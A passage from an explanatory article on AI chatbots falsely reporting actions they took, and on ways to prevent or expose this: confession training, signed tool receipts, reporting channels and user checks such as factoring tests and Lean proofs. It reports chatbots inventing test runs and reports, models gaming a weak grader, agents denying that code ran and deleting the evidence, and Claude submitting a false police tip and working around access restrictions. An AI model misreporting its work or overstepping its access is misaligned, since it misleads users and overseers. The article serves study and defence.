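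Even a clear result would come from a short, low-stakes task, and the effects could differ over three weeks and a million words. Researchers could look for the same pattern in the existing chat logs without deceiving anyone. If they labelled praise and claims of testing separately, they could extend Mehta and colleagues' model to estimate how much each raised the chance of a delusional message from the user, and for how long.

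## How false reports can be prevented or exposed

A company can try to stop its chatbot from making false reports, or it can help users recognise them. Each of the main proposals relies on the model, the software around it, the company's staff or the user.

### Training models to describe their abilities accurately

Adler recommends that companies stop their chatbots from misleading users about what the chatbots can do. If they could, even people who never check anything would be safer. He also suggests that companies make proper use of their safety tools and that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. These other measures, some of which Nolan summarises, would make a long false story harder to sustain.

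Some of OpenAI's work since then addresses users' distress. Before OpenAI released one new model, 170 physicians and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses about mental health and compared them with those of earlier models, according to Platformer. Clinicians can judge whether a reply would help someone in crisis, but they can't tell from its text whether the chatbot ran a simulation it claims to have run.

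*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that found false reports. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and tried to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. In one, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and given delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked it to go faster, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it couldn't do the work. The same method found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1 was more honest than GPT-5. But a search that starts from worsening moods is likely to miss false reports that please the user. ChatGPT's message about the cracked keys was good news for Brooks, so the search might have missed it.

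In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model, Kimi K2, playing the user. Each model received the same 14 opening messages, about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, once in the ChatGPT app and once through the API, which lets programs send text to a model directly. Research assistants pasted every message into the app by hand. Two research assistants scored each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

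In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply. The results also depended heavily on whether the test used the app or the API, and on when it was run. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. An earlier test of GPT-5 through the API, in August 2025, had found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model had the same name. Most researchers test models through the API, so their results may not apply to the app, and even an accurate result can go out of date within weeks.

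The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two assistants' scores agreed only moderately. It also didn't measure false reports of checks, so it can't show whether GPT-5 makes fewer of them. An auditor working in the app could count these reports by looking for replies that mention running a program but have no code box.

OpenAI has experimented with having a model confess to false reports in a separate statement, leaving its original answer unchanged. After the model answers, a further instruction tells it to list what the answer should have done, assess whether it did so and mention any uncertainties. The confession's score for honesty does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it lied.

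One result suggests that confessions could work even when graders are easy to fool, as human raters are when they can't see whether a program ran. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader, and the model learned to write answers that impressed the grader but were less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty.

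In OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time, which seems to be a share of all its answers, not just the bad ones. If so, the share of misbehaviour it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. The experiment was small, and a confession would help users only if the product requested it and showed it to them. Asking an ordinary chatbot to confess is no substitute. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to do so, it made new false reports along with its admissions.

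The main objection to relying on training is that users must take the company's word for the result. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Training also can't give a model a permanent list of its abilities, because these depend on the tools in each conversation. A model trained to answer that it can't read email will be wrong once a user connects a mailbox.

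### Showing records that the model cannot write

The software that runs a chatbot's tools can record what happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, some key facts from the result, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The software signs it with a code computed from these details and a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a run that didn't happen.

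Suppose ChatGPT reports that 10,000 simulations matched the shop-queue formula 98.7% of the time. The software can mark the claim as unsupported if there is no receipt, or point out the difference if the receipt records a match of 61.3%.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial replies, two-thirds of which contained an inserted falsehood. It caught 91% of the falsehoods, including 94.2% of the invented tool calls, and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. It is puzzling that the system missed any invented calls, because a simple lookup should catch every citation of a call that didn't exist.

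The system also wrongly flagged 4% of the honest replies, which would be a problem in a product. Williams and colleagues estimated that about 207 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies misstated or invented a tool's output. If Basu's system checked all 100,000 and did as well as in the test, it would catch about 188 of these and wrongly flag nearly 4,000 others. Fewer than 1 warning in 20 would be correct, and users would soon ignore them. Showing a record of what ran, without a verdict, might work better. For example, the interface could print "No code ran for this reply" under a reply that mentions a test, which would help users who don't know to look for a code box.

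There is some evidence that independent checks reduce false reports. In the customer-service simulations described in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), AI agents falsely claimed success 3% of the time where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44% to 52% where none could. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

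A model can misreport its work even when it has a record of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, one of them a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done it. In 67.9% of runs, the model didn't open every file. Four-fifths of the reports from those runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it was incomplete. The models' transcripts showed which files they had opened, but someone other than the model had to compare the transcripts with the reports.

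The main objection to execution records is that a genuine record can make a false claim look better supported than it is, for example when the record belongs to a different claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved evidence from one claim to another to test whether software would detect the swaps. It detected only 18% of them when the system stored the citation and the log separately, but 99% when each receipt also recorded the claim's exact wording and its position in the reply.

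But even a receipt attached to the right claim doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues wrote 16 claims that shared words with a source without being supported by it, and a simple word-matching rule accepted them all. A more careful rule still accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims in a larger test. A test that checks nothing would also get a genuine receipt. If a model claims to have read through a proof, there may be no tool call to record.

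### A reporting channel that reaches people

Brooks would have seen from execution records that ChatGPT hadn't reported anything, but he would still have needed someone to report the false claim to. Adler told Nolan that people accept AI makes mistakes but hope humans are watching the system and catching the worst cases. In Brooks's case, even a detailed complaint with transcripts brought mostly generic replies.

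ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have buttons for rating a reply, and their makers also take complaints through help pages. The user, not the model, presses these buttons, and a thumbs-down sends the company data without starting a conversation with staff. OpenAI told Adler in 2025 that ChatGPT could not start a human review itself, which is the clearest evidence on whether models can. It is reasonable to assume the same of Claude and Gemini unless their makers document a tool for it.

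A better reporting channel would issue a case number from the company's own system and send it to the user outside the chat. Anyone who doubted a chatbot's claim to have filed a report could then ask support to look up the number. The channel could also let users attach the whole conversation, so staff would see how it developed and not just the last few messages.

The obvious objection is the cost of handling reports from so many users. Kirgis and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 filed a report each week and each report took half an hour, the work would take 4,000 hours a week, or about 100 full-time staff. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that. If the model filed reports itself, for one user in 1,000 each week, the company would need 10,000 staff, most of them probably reading false alarms. A model could instead prepare a report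 and ask the user to send it, which would also keep private conversations from reaching staff without the user's consent.

A support channel helps most after a user begins to have doubts. Brooks tried to report ChatGPT only after he had stopped believing in his discovery, so even a perfect support team might have spared him some distress from then on, but it could not have helped him during the previous three weeks.

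### Checks that users can make

Users don't have to wait for companies to change their products. The most useful check depends on what the chatbot says it did.

| What the chatbot says it did | What to ask for | What this still won't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a test | The code and its output, from the product's own record | Whether the test could have failed |
| Passed a proof through a proof checker | The file, to run on another computer | Whether the formal statement means what the user intends |
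| Contacted someone | Confirmation from that person | Whether they agree with the message |
| Reported the conversation to its maker | A case number that support staff can look up | Whether anyone will act on it |
| Is working in the background | An entry in the product's list of tasks | Whether the result will be any good |

The code or log has to come from the software that ran the test, because a chatbot that invents a test can also invent its output. Running the code again on another computer shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but someone still has to read the code to rule out a test that checks nothing.

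A fresh conversation can help users check a chatbot's claims, preferably in a mode that doesn't use the product's memory. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. The user should paste in the code or the theory without saying whose idea it is, and leave out the first chatbot's verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent had finished its task. A claim that "all tests passed" could sway a second chatbot in the same way.

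The wording of the question also matters, as Brooks found with Gemini. Asking "Is this a breakthrough?" encourages the chatbot to agree, and asking "What is wrong with this?" encourages it to find a fault even in sound work. A narrower question is better, such as "Does this program have access to the answer before it starts searching?" The reply should cite particular lines of code, which the user can then examine or show to a programmer. The second chatbot could still be wrong, or claim to have run code that it hasn't, so its opinion alone isn't conclusive.

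The main objection to relying on users is that the people who most need these checks are the least able to make them. Brooks couldn't read the code on his laptop, and someone who is hardly sleeping may not think of asking a neutral question. Even calm users rarely check, as Ding and colleagues found with citations. These checks are more realistic for a relative, colleague or journalist who hears about the discovery from the user.

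### Factoring a number that someone else chose

Even a beginner can check some claims. For example, a method said to break RSA encryption has to split a large number into its two prime factors. Finding the factors may be extremely hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. If someone claims that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two and see whether the result is 8,051.

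The number has to come from someone else. If the user or the chatbot chooses it, the program may already contain the answer. For a claim like Brooks's, the test could go like this:

1. A friend uses standard software to generate two random primes of about 155 digits each, multiplies them and sends the user only the product.
2. Before starting, they agree on a deadline in writing. Success means two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give the friend's number.
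3. The user runs the method.
4. The friend multiplies whatever comes back.

The test needs a written deadline because otherwise a chatbot can describe any failure as the first phase of a larger project. If the method produces no factors by the deadline, it has failed, however promising the chatbot says the partial results are. A method that doesn't work has almost no chance of passing by luck.

The number also has to be hard enough to factor. Factoring 8,051 doesn't show that a method is good, because trying the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. An even quicker way is to write 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This old trick works well whenever the two primes are close together, so a badly chosen number can make an ordinary method look impressive. Free software can factor much larger numbers than 8,051, so the friend should first look up what existing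 methods can do. In May 2025, a method that factored a number as large as the friend's would have deserved attention.

Failing the test would refute the claim to have broken RSA but not necessarily the rest of the theory. Chronoarithmics was too vague to refute directly, but ChatGPT kept presenting specific successes as proof of it, and a similar test could have checked each one. If a theory makes no prediction that could turn out wrong, no result can confirm it.

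### What a proof checker settles

Some mathematical results can't be checked with a single multiplication, but a proof checker can test their proofs. In Lean, one of the best known, the author writes a precise statement and the steps meant to prove it as code. A small core program then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the proof, or on how confident either of them is. A user who can't follow the mathematics can still run the file on their own computer.

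An incomplete proof can appear to pass Lean's check. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which produces only a warning, or add the hard part of the proof as an assumption. Lean's command for listing what a proof relies on reveals both problems.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the user intends. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to prove that a new method can factor any number quickly. The chatbot writes a file, and Lean accepts it, but the file proves only that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. That has been known since ancient Greece, and it doesn't mention the user's method or its speed. The chatbot's claim that Lean accepted the proof would be true, but the user could easily think Lean had confirmed the method.

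Smaller differences between what a familiar-looking formula states and what its author meant can be harder to notice. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but Lean can check the rest of the proof.

Lean could check whether the conclusions of Irwin's physics theory followed from its assumptions about space and time, but only measurements could show whether those assumptions were true.

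### When the chatbot really could have done it

In spring 2025, a user who knew ChatGPT's abilities could reject many false reports, such as a claim to have sent an email, without checking anything. That method is much less reliable in 2026, because models write research-level proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts, and some can fill in forms on real websites.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It was working on an exercise in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, almost 12 weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, labelled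 as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

The police did receive the tip, although the information in it was false. If Claude had told a user that it had sent a tip to the Philadelphia police, the user might reasonably have assumed that Claude had made this up too. The police could confirm that the tip was sent because they had their own record of it. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot contacted someone can likewise ask the recipient.

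Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other such cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

Models that can act can also falsely deny having acted. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a program could load a file in place of a standard piece of software and so run the wrong code. The wrong code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the problem in only 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code left behind, so a user who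 inspected the project afterwards would have found nothing wrong.
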